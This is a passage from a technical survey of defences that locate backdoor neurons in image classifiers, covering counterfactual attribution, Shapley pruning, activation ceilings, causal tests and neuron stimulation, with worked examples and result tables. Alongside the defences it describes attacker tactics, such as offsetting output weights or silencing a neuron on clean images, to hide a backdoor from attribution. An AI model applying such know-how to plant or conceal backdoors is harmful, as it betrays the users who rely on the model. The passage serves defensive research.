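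Researchers working on other problems still commonly explain only the top prediction. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) look for neurons that support narrow shortcuts, and they attribute only the highest logit. This suits their purpose, which is to find what drives confident answers. On clean inputs, it would miss a backdoor neuron for the same reason that explaining A misses neuron 4.

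### Raising a logit and switching the prediction

In the 2023 version, Sikka and colleagues describe attribution as a measure of a neuron's importance in switching the prediction to another class. A contribution to the logit of $c$ is not quite that, because a switch requires $c$ to overtake the predicted class $s$. The corresponding quantity in the last layer is

$$(w_{ci} - w_{si})\, z_i .$$

The two can disagree badly. Adding the same number to all of a neuron's output weights shifts every logit equally and leaves the predictions and probabilities unchanged. If someone adds 4 to neuron 1's three weights in the backdoored network, neuron 1 supplies 12 of the 13.4 points in T's logit on the clean A-input, or 90%, and neuron 4 drops to second place. Their scores under the switching formula stay the same, at −6 for neuron 1 and 1.2 for neuron 4.

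Ordinary training rarely creates such offsets, because with the usual loss the updates to a neuron's output weights sum to zero across the classes. But an attacker who delivers the finished weights can add offsets deliberately. The defender can cancel them by using the switching formula or by subtracting each neuron's average output weight over all classes before ranking.

### Attribution in earlier layers

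A neuron in an earlier layer affects a logit through many later weights and non-linear functions, so there is no single weight to multiply by. The simplest substitute is gradient times activation,

$$a_i \, \frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial a_i},$$

where the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with the neuron's activation $a_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the method for input features and an arbitrary output $c$. They note that researchers usually choose the output for the correct class, but nothing in the formula requires this. In the last layer the gradient equals $w_{ci}$, so the formula gives $w_{ci} z_i$ again.

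The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a logit rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is too, even though the neuron adds 1 to the logit.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to avoid such failures. The method starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input. Applied to the activations $a$ of a layer, with baseline $a'$, it is

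$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell_c\big(a' + \lambda (a - a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\, d\lambda .$$

In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points along the path. In the example with the flat region, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the length of the path, gives the correct attribution of 1.

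The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that it lets us read each attribution as a share of the total change. Integrated gradients also always give the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. The neuron with the offset weights does not contradict this, because the offset changes the function that computes the logit, though not the one that computes the probabilities.

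Several proofs each show that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a particular set of such requirements. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these proofs all fix the type of attribution and the path in advance, so they do not show that the method is free of assumptions. The baseline is another choice, and it can determine whether a ghost neuron is visible. In the last layer, the attribution with baseline $z'$ is $w_{ci}(z_i - z'_i)$. With a baseline of zero, neuron 4 has an attribution of 1.2 for T on the clean A-input. If the baseline is its mean clean activation of 0.6, the attribution is −0.6. When each neuron's baseline is its mean clean activation, its average attribution over all the clean images is zero, so these averages cannot be used to rank the neurons.

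Sikka and colleagues tried both methods and found that gradient times activation worked less well on adversarially trained networks, whose training images include small changes designed to cause errors. They suspect that it is worse at recovering ghost neurons in these networks. But with a linear last layer and a baseline of zero, both methods give exactly $w_{ci} z_i$. If both attributed the same logit to penultimate activations, the difference in performance must come from a different baseline or path, or from chance.

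Both methods can miss a neuron that responds to the trigger, because the trigger can raise its activation $a$ beyond the values at which they compute gradients. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, and the trigger raises $a$ from 0.4 to 3. That neuron's output then rises from 0 to 2. On the clean image, the gradient is zero at 0.4 and along the whole path from the baseline of 0 that integrated gradients use, so both attributions are zero.

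### Why a robust trigger might use few neurons

Sikka and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a backdoor should be concentrated in a few penultimate neurons. In Theorem 1, they state that training a backdoored network to respond robustly to its trigger concentrates the attributions on a small set of features that encode the trigger. Here "robustly" means that the network must still output the target class after small changes to the triggered image. They assume that a practical trigger must tolerate such changes.

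The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are only two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, so each penultimate neuron has one weight $w_i$, and a positive weight favours class 1.
- The loss has the form $g(-y\sum_i w_i z_i)$, where $g$ never decreases. Common losses such as the logistic loss fit this form.
- A small change to the image can move every penultimate activation by up to $\varepsilon$, each in the most harmful direction.
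- A neuron's attribution is its weight.

The most harmful change reduces each neuron's support for the correct label by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the loss becomes

$$g\Big(\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| - y\sum_i w_i z_i\Big).$$

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in the direction that reduces this loss. With a step size of one, the change is

$$\Delta_i = g'(\cdot)\,\big(y z_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big),$$

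where $g'$ is the slope of $g$ and $\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ is the sign of the weight. For a group $S$ of neurons, such as those that encode the trigger, the proof takes a weighted average of these changes:

$$\Delta_S = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i \Delta_i}{\sum_{i\in S} |w_i|} = g'(\cdot)\,(\gamma_S - \varepsilon), \qquad \gamma_S = \frac{y\sum_{i\in S} w_i z_i}{\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|}.$$

The quantity $\gamma_S$ is the group's support for the label per unit of weight. Robust training in effect applies a penalty of $\varepsilon$ to each unit of weight, so the group's weights grow overall if $\gamma_S$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and shrink if it is smaller.

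Suppose two neurons with positive weights have activations of 1.5 and 0.3 on a triggered image labelled 1. Without the robustness requirement, both weights grow, in proportion to 1.5 and 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first weight grows in proportion to 1.0 and the second shrinks in proportion to 0.2. Over many steps, this would shift the backdoor's weight towards the stronger neuron.

### What the theorem leaves open

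The proof would still hold if $S$ stood for the neurons that detect a dog's ears instead of the trigger. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a result of almost the same form for features in general, without mentioning backdoors. The paper also shows the effect in ordinary image classifiers, using the Gini index to measure how unevenly attribution is spread over the pixels. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few pixels have most of the attribution.

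| Dataset | Rise in Gini index, adversarial training | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Rise in Gini index, penalty on weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 |

These figures concern pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about penultimate neurons. Still, robust training made attributions more concentrated in networks without backdoors, so concentration alone cannot be a sign of tampering. If attributions really are more concentrated in backdoored networks than in benign ones, this may be because a trigger is a much simpler pattern than a natural class, a difference the theorem does not account for.

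The theorem also does not limit the number of neurons involved. If 200 neurons each have an activation of 0.6 on triggered images and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, all 200 exceed $\varepsilon$ and their weights can keep growing. The argument shows that the weights of weak neurons shrink, but a backdoor spread over many sufficiently strong neurons would survive.

Sikka and colleagues do not fully justify the step in their proof from one training image to an average over many. Chalasani and colleagues assume that the slope of $g$ never decreases, and that the features in $S$ are independent of the others once the label is known. Under these conditions, a group whose average support is below $\varepsilon$ must shrink on average. Sikka and colleagues state neither condition, and without them such a group could still grow if its support happened to be strongest on the images with the largest loss.

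Both proofs describe a single training step for a single layer of weights. Chalasani and colleagues say they wanted to analyse the final weights but found this too difficult. In a deep network, the earlier layers are learning at the same time and could raise a weak neuron's activation above the penalty. A small change to the pixels is also unlikely to push hundreds of penultimate neurons in their worst directions at once, since they all depend on the same image. An attacker can also make a trigger robust by varying its position, size and colour during training, which is a milder requirement than surviving the worst possible change.

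### Two observations, one of them only observed

Sikka and colleagues draw two observations from their analysis. Observation 1 is that a robust trigger is encoded in a few features of the penultimate layer, which they take to follow from the theorem. Observation 2 is that these features have high attribution on clean images when the counterfactual class is the attacker's target. The search method depends on Observation 2, which the theorem does not prove.

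The gap arises because the theorem and the method define attribution differently. In the theorem, a neuron's attribution is its weight $w_i$, which is the same for every image. If the method used that definition, Observation 2 would be true automatically, but the defender could read off the weights without needing clean images. The method instead multiplies the weight by the activation, so a trigger neuron with zero activation on clean images has zero attribution on them, however large its weight. The proof does not rule out such a neuron, because it covers activations on triggered images only.

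The support for Observation 2 is therefore empirical, and it comes from the single backdoored network in which attributions on triggered and clean images agreed. Some of this agreement is built in. In the last layer the two attributions are

$$w_{ti}\,\bar z_i^{\text{triggered}} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{ti}\,\bar z_i^{\text{clean}},$$

and the shared weight makes them tend to rise and fall together even if the activations are unrelated. The same comparison in a benign network, with the same pattern pasted onto the images, would show how much agreement to expect without a backdoor. Comparing the mean activations directly would remove the shared weight.

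The authors say that clean images reproduce the ranking from triggered images only "within some error margin". The 2020 abstract calls the behaviour of ghost neurons an "observation", while the 2023 abstract calls it an "intuition" and claims theoretical support only for the concentration of attributions.

### Looking only at the penultimate layer

The penultimate layer suits this search because anything that changes the output must pass through it and attribution there is exact. Sikka and colleagues accept that ghost neurons can exist in several layers, but report that analysing this one is enough to detect backdoored networks.

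Ranking penultimate neurons by relative attribution may not be enough to locate the backdoor, because it can show which of these neurons the trigger affects but not where the network first detects the trigger. A penultimate neuron can combine the output of a trigger detector in an earlier layer with evidence from natural patterns, so removing the neuron would remove both. A channel in an earlier layer might respond to the trigger alone.

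Kiourti and colleagues showed how much the choice of layer can matter. Using only attributions to pixels, they detected 0.34% of images with Instagram filters and none of those with smooth triggers, which are faint patterns without sharp edges. When they also searched the intermediate layers, they detected 93.98% of the filtered images and 98.84% of those with smooth triggers. They then tested individual layers in 23 backdoored traffic-sign networks.

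| Activation layer | Triggered images detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 23.7% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 37.9% |
| 12 | 98.9% | 16.0% |
| 15 | 90.6% | 31.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0% |

The method worked at layer 15 and failed almost completely at layer 20, so a search confined to one layer can miss a trigger that is easy to detect a few layers earlier. The result doesn't show that counterfactual attribution would also fail at layer 20, because Kiourti and colleagues had triggered images and required the suspicious features to work when copied into other images.

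Sikka and colleagues' ranking could be extended to earlier layers, but attribution is no longer exact there. A trigger detector whose activation on clean inputs stays below the next layer's threshold would have zero attribution for every class.

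## Shapley values, causal tests and back-propagated scores

A gradient can miss neurons that stay below a threshold on clean images. It can also miss two neurons that each make the other unnecessary. Researchers have also scored neurons by pruning them in many combinations, by changing their activations by a fixed amount, and by passing the output score back layer by layer.

### Dividing the backdoor among its neurons

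The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Here the participants are the $n$ neurons of a network, which form the set $N$, and the proceeds are the attack success rate. Let $m(S)$ be the attack success rate when we keep the neurons in the set $S$ and prune the rest. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is a weighted average of the change it makes when we add it to each set that lacks it:

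$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(m(S\cup\{i\}) - m(S)\big).$$

Suppose we prune all the neurons one at a time in a random order. The fraction weighting each term is the probability that exactly the set $S$ remains after we prune neuron $i$, so $\varphi_i$ is the average drop in the attack success rate when we prune neuron $i$.

The table compares two hypothetical backdoors. In the first, either of two neurons can carry the trigger's effect alone. In the second, the backdoor needs both.

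| | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, both neurons present | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, one neuron pruned | 100% | 0% |
| Attack success, both neurons pruned | 0% | 0% |
| Drop from pruning one neuron alone | 0 | 100 points |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 50 points | 50 points |

Removing one neuron at a time gives both neurons in the first backdoor a score of zero, as Zheng and colleagues' pruning sensitivity does. If both are removed in random order, removing the first has no effect and removing the second disables the backdoor. Each neuron is second half the time, so its Shapley value, the average effect of removing it, is 50 points.

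A gradient can fail in the same way. If the next layer computes $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the two neurons, and the trigger sets both to 1, both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give each neuron half the credit.

The Shapley values always add up to the total change in attack success. The two backdoors in the table have the same Shapley values, even though pruning one neuron disables only the second backdoor. A defender therefore has to prune the top-ranked neurons as a group and check the result.

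### Pruning by estimated Shapley value

A layer of 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ subsets, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, estimate it instead. Their method, ShapPruning, draws a random order, prunes the neurons in that order, and records how much the attack success rate falls at each step. It averages the results over 50 orders and takes two shortcuts:

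- **Discarding threshold.** Once the attack success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%, the method abandons that order. It records nothing for the neurons it did not reach. Recording zeros would penalise important neurons that happened to come late.
- **ε-greedy ordering.** After the first 30 orders, the method puts likely culprits near the front. At each position it picks from the neurons with the highest current estimates with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and from the others with probability $\varepsilon$. The value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 for the next ten orders and 0.3 after that.

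Guan and colleagues tested the shortcuts by comparing the resulting ranking with one based on 5,000 orders. Of the 50 neurons that ShapPruning ranked highest, 46 were in the top 70 of the 5,000-order ranking. An earlier estimator, T-MAB, found only 27 with the same number of orders.

The discarding threshold changes what the method estimates. When a backdoor needs both of two neurons, pruning either one first reduces attack success to zero, and the method never records a value for the other. Each neuron then scores 100 points instead of 50. The threshold therefore gives extra weight to neurons whose pruning disables the backdoor while most of the network is intact, which suits a defender who wants to prune as little as possible.

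To measure attack success without the real trigger, ShapPruning uses trigger inversion, the same search for small patterns as Neural Cleanse. It treats the class with the smallest pattern as the target and adds that pattern to the clean images. The reconstructed triggers were in roughly the right place but differed from the real ones in shape and colour.

Guan and colleagues gave the defender one clean image per class, or ten images for CIFAR-10. They compared ShapPruning with Neural Cleanse, which retrains the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger. All figures in the table are percentages except in the last column.

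| Attack and dataset | Attack success before | After Neural Cleanse | After ShapPruning | ShapPruning with the real trigger | Accuracy lost by ShapPruning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.57 | 46.32 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Trojan, German traffic signs | 92.06 | 2.01 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| Glasses, YouTube faces | 100.00 | 64.34 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 2.45 |
| Input-aware, digits | 99.37 | 43.55 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
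| WaNet, German traffic signs | 98.10 | 97.11 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Both defences start from an imperfect trigger, but ShapPruning uses it only to rank neurons. A rough trigger seems good enough for that, since using the real trigger improved the results only slightly. ShapPruning removed about 1% of the neurons, compared with about 25% for Fine-Pruning. ShapPruning also retrains the network on the few available images, but attack success had already fallen sharply during pruning.

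The WaNet and input-aware results are the most surprising, because ShapPruning reconstructs a single pattern for all images and neither attack uses one. Pruning the neurons that the reconstructed pattern relied on still stopped both attacks. Guan and colleagues conclude that such attacks also depend on a small number of sensitive neurons, though they tested only one network for each attack.

ShapPruning also has a version for defenders with no data. It generates images whose activations match the averages and variances stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics recorded during training. Pruning with these images lowers accuracy more than pruning with real data, so the method also estimates each neuron's Shapley value for clean accuracy. It then prunes neurons that matter to the attack but not to clean accuracy, which should spare those that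 contribute to both. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0.90% and accuracy from 86.51% to 83.04%.

On the traffic-sign network, trigger inversion took about 11 minutes and the Shapley estimation about 10. Guan and colleagues would prefer to calculate Shapley values from clean data alone but leave this to future work. ShapPruning cannot locate a backdoor if trigger inversion fails to find a pattern that activates it.

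### Selecting neurons with SHAP

SHAP is a widely used tool that approximates Shapley values for individual predictions. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied it to the 12th layer of one clean ResNet-18 network and eleven with different backdoors, all trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, they selected the 1% of the layer's neurons that contributed most on triggered images, then compared those neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs.

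In the backdoored networks, the selected neurons had much higher activations on triggered inputs than on clean ones. When Cheng and colleagues applied a BadNets patch to the clean network's inputs, the activations on patched and clean inputs looked the same.

Some of the difference could come from how the neurons were selected, because neurons that matter most on triggered images tend to have high activations on those images. The clean network provides a check, since its neurons went through the same selection and showed no gap. But the check covers only a small patch, and an Instagram filter might shift activations even in a clean network. The comparison also treats clean images as a single group, so it does not show whether the neurons respond more to the target class than to other classes.

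A defender could not repeat the selection, because SHAP needs triggered images to identify these neurons. UNIT, the defence that Cheng and colleagues built on the observation, avoids the problem by limiting every neuron. It gives neuron $i$ a ceiling $\sigma_i$ and replaces its activation $a_i$ with

$$\hat a_i = \min(a_i, \sigma_i).$$

The defender needs clean images amounting to 5% of the training set and uses a fifth of them for checking. Each ceiling starts at the neuron's mean clean activation plus four standard deviations. UNIT then adjusts the ceilings to minimise

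$$L_{\text{clean}}(\sigma) + \alpha \sum_i |\sigma_i| .$$

The second term pushes the ceilings down. After each of about 50 steps, UNIT doubles $\alpha$ if accuracy on the checking images has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points, and halves it otherwise. It selects the tightest ceilings that keep the accuracy loss within this limit.

A ceiling on a neuron's activation can disable its backdoor use and preserve its clean use. In the invented four-neuron network, neuron 4's activation is 1 on the clean T-input and 3 on the triggered A-input. A ceiling of 1 lowers T's logit on the triggered input from 9.2 to 3.2, below A's 6, and leaves the clean logits unchanged. Pruning neuron 4 would also stop the attack, but it would halve T's logit on the clean T-input.

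Setting a separate ceiling for each neuron makes a large difference. Cheng and colleagues also tried placing every ceiling the same number of standard deviations above the mean, testing this against DFST, an attack that transforms the style of the whole image. At 3.5 standard deviations, accuracy was about 90% and attack success was 20%. At 1.5, attack success fell to 4%, but accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT achieved the same 4% attack success with 91.6% accuracy.

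Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT reduced average attack success from 98.39% to 3.20%, while accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. The best of seven other defences reduced attack success to 8.08%. UNIT did worst against Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make triggered and clean images produce similar activations inside the network, where 15.03% of attacks succeeded. UNIT also lowered accuracy by 0.32 to 2.83 percentage points in networks without a backdoor. These results show that excessive activations are important to most of the attacks, but UNIT does not identify which neurons produce them.

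### Causal tests for natural triggers

A semantic backdoor uses a feature that already occurs in ordinary images as its trigger. An attacker might relabel all the green cars in a training set as frogs, without changing any pixels. A network trained on this set then classifies green cars as frogs but recognises other cars correctly. Trigger inversion is poorly suited to these backdoors because it looks for unusually small patterns, while a natural feature can be any size.

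Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, developed a method for such backdoors called SODA. It intervenes on one neuron at a time, replacing its activation $z_i$ with $a z_i + b$, and measures how the average logit of each class changes on clean images:

$$\mathrm{CA}_{c,i} = \left|\, \bar\ell_c - \bar\ell_c^{\;\mathrm{do}(z_i \,\to\, a z_i + b)} \right| .$$

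The "do" means that we set the value directly instead of letting an image determine it. Sun and colleagues used $a = b = 1$, so the intervention adds 1 to the activation. Adding a constant reveals a neuron's influence even if its activation is zero on every clean image, in which case removing the neuron or multiplying its activation would change nothing.

SODA examines the last dense layer. If a neuron there feeds directly into the logits, adding 1 to its activation changes the logit of class $c$ by exactly $w_{ci}$, so its causal attribution is $|w_{ci}|$ whatever the clean images contain. In the invented network, neuron 4 scores 3 for T and neuron 3 scores 1. An attacker who silenced neuron 4 on clean images could hide it from Sikka and colleagues' ranking but not from this one. However, because SODA takes the absolute value, a neuron that lowers the target logit scores as highly as one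 that raises it by the same amount.

To check the attributions, Sun and colleagues used 14 backdoored networks and images with the real trigger. They called a neuron "guilty" if its activation stood out only on triggered images, and "benign" if it stood out only on clean ones. The neurons whose causal attributions for the target class stood out included 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones. Influence estimation, which measures the effect of leaving neurons out, selected 63.2% of the guilty neurons and 76.4% of the benign ones.

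This test omits any neuron that stands out on both kinds of image, so it gives little information about neurons with two uses. Like TAC, the "guilty" label describes a neuron's response to the trigger, not its effect on the target logit.

To find the target class, SODA compares each class's list of causal attributions with the average list for the other classes, and flags a class whose correlation with that average is unusually low. In one network that classified images of the digit 8 on a blue background as 3, the correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other digits. SODA then looks for the source class, whose clean images produce an unusually high logit for the target class. In this network, the source class was 8.

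Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks trained on six image datasets. Fourteen of the networks had a backdoor and seven did not. SODA identified both the source and target classes in all 14 backdoored networks, raised no false alarms, and took less than three minutes per network. Neural Cleanse correctly identified none of the 14 backdoors and flagged three clean networks.

Leaving out single neurons identified only three of the backdoors. SubSample, which resembles a Shapley calculation but uses subsets of one fixed size, identified the same three. Its failure on the others shows a limit of Shapley values computed on clean data. If a neuron's activation is zero on every test image, pruning it has no effect in any combination, so its Shapley value is zero. ShapPruning avoids this by using a reconstructed trigger, and SODA by raising the activation by hand.

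To remove a backdoor, SODA changes clean images from the source class until the network assigns them to the target class. It adds about 100 such images, with their original labels, to a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. It then retrains only the weights on paths through the suspect neurons. Average attack success fell from 97.2% to 0%, and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

The zero is less certain than it looks because test images with these features are rare. The reported changes in attack success for the green-car network are almost exactly multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the test set contained only seven green cars.

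SODA's performance also depends on which layer it analyses. In two backdoored networks, it found both backdoors from the last layer and from another deep layer, only one from a middle layer, and neither from a shallow layer. Analysing the shallow layer took nearly ten hours, compared with less than a minute for the last layer.

Sun and colleagues also trained networks to evade SODA by making the last layer's activations more alike across images. The networks evaded it only when their accuracy fell to about 21% or less. However, an attacker who knows that SODA measures output weights could try to disguise those weights directly, which would be a harder test.

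### Finding the neurons to keep

A defender can also look for the neurons that ordinary predictions need and weaken the rest. Xiao, Huang and colleagues, in *CL-Guard*, presented at a conference in 2026, do this with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with a score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer. If $R_k$ is the score of neuron $k$, the score of neuron $j$ in the layer before is

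$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\,(a_j - \tilde a_j)}{\sum_{j'} w_{j'k}\,a_{j'}}\; R_k ,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. The term $\tilde a_j$ is a part of the activation that Xiao and colleagues treat as interference and estimate separately. Without this correction, a neuron with a score of 6 that receives 2 units of input from one neuron and 1 from another would pass back 4 and 2.

The correction is the main difference between this rule and a gradient. Without it, the rule gives exactly gradient times activation in a network of ReLU layers if we start from a logit. This is because an active ReLU neuron's output equals its total input, so dividing its score by that input leaves only its gradient.

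CL-Guard turns the scores into grades in three stages, using only clean images:

1. For each image, neurons in the top quarter of their layer get a grade of 2, those in the next quarter get 1, and the rest get 0.
2. For each class, a neuron gets 0 if it had that grade on at least half the images. Otherwise it gets 1 or 2, whichever was more common, with ties going to 1.
3. For the whole network, each neuron keeps the highest grade it has for any class.

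About 30% of the neurons get a grade of 2. CL-Guard adds randomly chosen grade-1 neurons until it has 60% of the total, and repeats the draw to find the set that best preserves accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues warn that backdoor neurons can also rank highly for the target class, and they present the third stage as a protection against this. As they describe it, however, the rule has the opposite effect, because a neuron that is important only for the target class keeps its grade of 2 and joins the protected set. In the invented network, neuron 4 ties with neuron 3 for the highest contribution on the clean T-input, so CL-Guard could easily keep it. Requiring a high grade for several classes would exclude neuron 4, but would also exclude neurons that recognise a single class.

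The defence therefore relies heavily on its training stages. CL-Guard first masks the neurons outside the protected set and trains the protected ones on clean data. It then trains a sparse network and a full network together. The two networks share a feature extractor but have separate classifiers, and each learns partly from the other's outputs. During this stage, the sparse network can take on useful weights from outside the original protected set. The sparse network becomes the final model.

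Xiao and colleagues used clean data amounting to 10% of the training set and compared CL-Guard with five other defences. The table includes FT-SAM, which retrains the whole network to disturb backdoor neurons.

| Dataset | Number of attacks | Accuracy before | FT-SAM: accuracy / attack success | CL-Guard: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 92.50% | 92.75% / 8.04% | 92.48% / 2.58% |
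| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 57.22% | 49.67% / 33.45% | 52.54% / 2.11% |

Replacing the selected neurons with random ones lowered accuracy and raised attack success, so the selection helps. Training one network instead of two also worsened the results. The experiments show that CL-Guard removes backdoors well, but they do not measure how many backdoor neurons remain in the protected set.

### Testing attributions against a known answer

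These attribution scores are hard to check on networks trained on ordinary images, because nobody knows which features those networks really use. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) solve this by planting a backdoor, so that a trigger in a known position controls the prediction. Their benchmark, BackX, tests attributions to input pixels, not to neurons.

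For each triggered image $\tilde x$, an attribution method ranks the pixels by their contribution to the target class. BackX replaces the highest-ranked share of them with the pixels of the clean original $x$:

$$\hat x = \tilde x \odot (1 - S) + x \odot S,$$

where the mask $S$ is 1 for the selected pixels. If the method has found the trigger, the attack should fail on $\hat x$. BackX measures the remaining attack success and the share of trigger pixels that the method selected. It also checks whether the logits of the target class and the true class return to their clean values. A method that lowered the target logit without restoring the true class might only have disrupted the image.

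Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used a watermark trigger on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they also used an almost invisible trigger that differs from image to image.

- Gradient methods, which use gradients at the input or at noisy copies of it, did best on CIFAR-10.
- Integration methods, including integrated gradients, did best on the traffic signs and were the most consistent across datasets.
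- Methods based on class activation maps, which enlarge a coarse map from a convolutional layer, were generally weaker with the watermark. They came closer to the others with the invisible trigger.

SmoothGrad and AGI were the best at locating important pixels. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and AGI integrates gradients from adversarial versions of it. AGI was less stable because it chooses classes at random. All nine methods were better at lowering the target logit than at restoring the true class's logit.

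Gradient methods worked better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions. Both gradient and integration methods located triggers better when used to explain logits instead of probabilities, which supports Sikka and colleagues' use of logits.

Yang and colleagues conclude that defenders will not necessarily find invisible triggers harder to locate than visible ones. Making the trigger more visible did not help the methods find it, and changing the share of poisoned training images had little effect. They recommend detailed attribution methods that use altered copies of the input, despite the extra computation. They appear to mean methods such as SmoothGrad and AGI, because BackX excludes SHAP as unreliable and computationally demanding. They also recommend combining class activation maps with pixel-level gradients.

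BackX also excludes layer-wise relevance propagation, on the grounds that it can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function. The benchmark therefore provides no direct evidence about the scores in ShapPruning, SODA or CL-Guard. It also tests only explanations of predictions on triggered images, not clean ones.

Extending the benchmark to neurons would be difficult because planting a backdoor determines which pixels matter but not which neurons the network uses to detect them. Researchers would first have to identify those neurons in each network, for example by measuring TAC and then pruning groups of neurons with the real trigger present.

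## Exciting suspect neurons and watching the predictions

Excitation, also called stimulation, tests how a neuron could affect the output at a higher activation, whereas attribution measures its contribution at its current activation. The defender raises the neuron's activation directly, runs the remaining layers and reads the new logits. This requires no trigger, because the defender supplies the activation that the trigger would otherwise produce.

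SODA adds 1 to a single activation, which is a mild form of this experiment. Stronger forms raise activations until the prediction changes. In the invented four-neuron network, the top suspect on the clean A-input is neuron 4. Raising its activation to $v$ makes T's logit $0.2 + 3v$, which passes A's logit of 6 when $v$ exceeds 1.93. In the benign version, the top suspect is neuron 3, and raising its activation to $v$ makes T's logit $0.2 + 2v$.

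| | Backdoored network, neuron 4 | Benign network, neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean A-input | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Activation at which T overtakes A | 1.93 | 2.9 |
| Amount to add | 1.53 | 2.7 |
| Factor to multiply by | 4.8 | 14.5 |

Multiplication makes the two networks look further apart than they are, because neuron 3 starts from half the activation.

The prediction changes in both networks. In the benign one, it changes at a natural activation, since clean T-inputs already raise neuron 3 to an activation of 3. A neuron that detects a genuine feature of a class raises that class's logit, as a backdoor neuron does, so excitation has to be combined with another test.

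### The stimulation function of one neuron

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests each suspect neuron by trying to build a trigger for it. The name is short for Artificial Brain Stimulation and comes from the medical technique of applying a current to parts of the brain and observing the response. The defender needs the network and at least one clean image per class.

For a neuron $\alpha$, ABS runs a clean image through the network and holds the other neurons in $\alpha$'s layer at the activations they have on that image. It then varies $\alpha$'s activation $x$ and records the logit $Z_c(x)$ of every class $c$. Liu and colleagues call $Z_c$ the neuron stimulation function.

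The function has a simple shape in a ReLU network. A neuron $\gamma$ in the next layer computes

$$f_\gamma(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\alpha\gamma}\, x + r_\gamma),$$

where $r_\gamma$ is the fixed input from the other neurons plus the bias. This is zero on one side of $x = -r_\gamma / w_{\alpha\gamma}$ and a sloping line on the other. Each later layer adds such functions together and applies the ReLU again, so the logits are also made of straight segments, with more and more bends.

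A logit can rise and then fall as a neuron's activation $x$ increases. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2, then returns to 0 at $x = 3$. The stimulation function shows this peak, but the gradient on a clean image with $x = 0.4$ is zero. Stimulation can therefore find neurons whose clean activations stay below the next layer's threshold.

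If $\alpha$ is in the penultimate layer, the function is a single straight line whose slope is the output weight $w_{c\alpha}$. Stimulation measures the same thing as SODA in that layer.

Calculating every bend exactly is slow. A network with $N$ neurons per layer and $k$ layers remaining can have on the order of $N^k$ bends, and the exact algorithm took hours on a ResNet. ABS samples the function instead. It starts from the neuron's actual activation and works outwards in both directions, adding points wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie roughly on a line. It uses slightly different sampling points for different classes, because a narrow peak in one class's logit often coincides with a bend in another's. It stops sampling at the upper end when all the slopes have stayed constant over increasingly long steps.

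### Choosing the candidates

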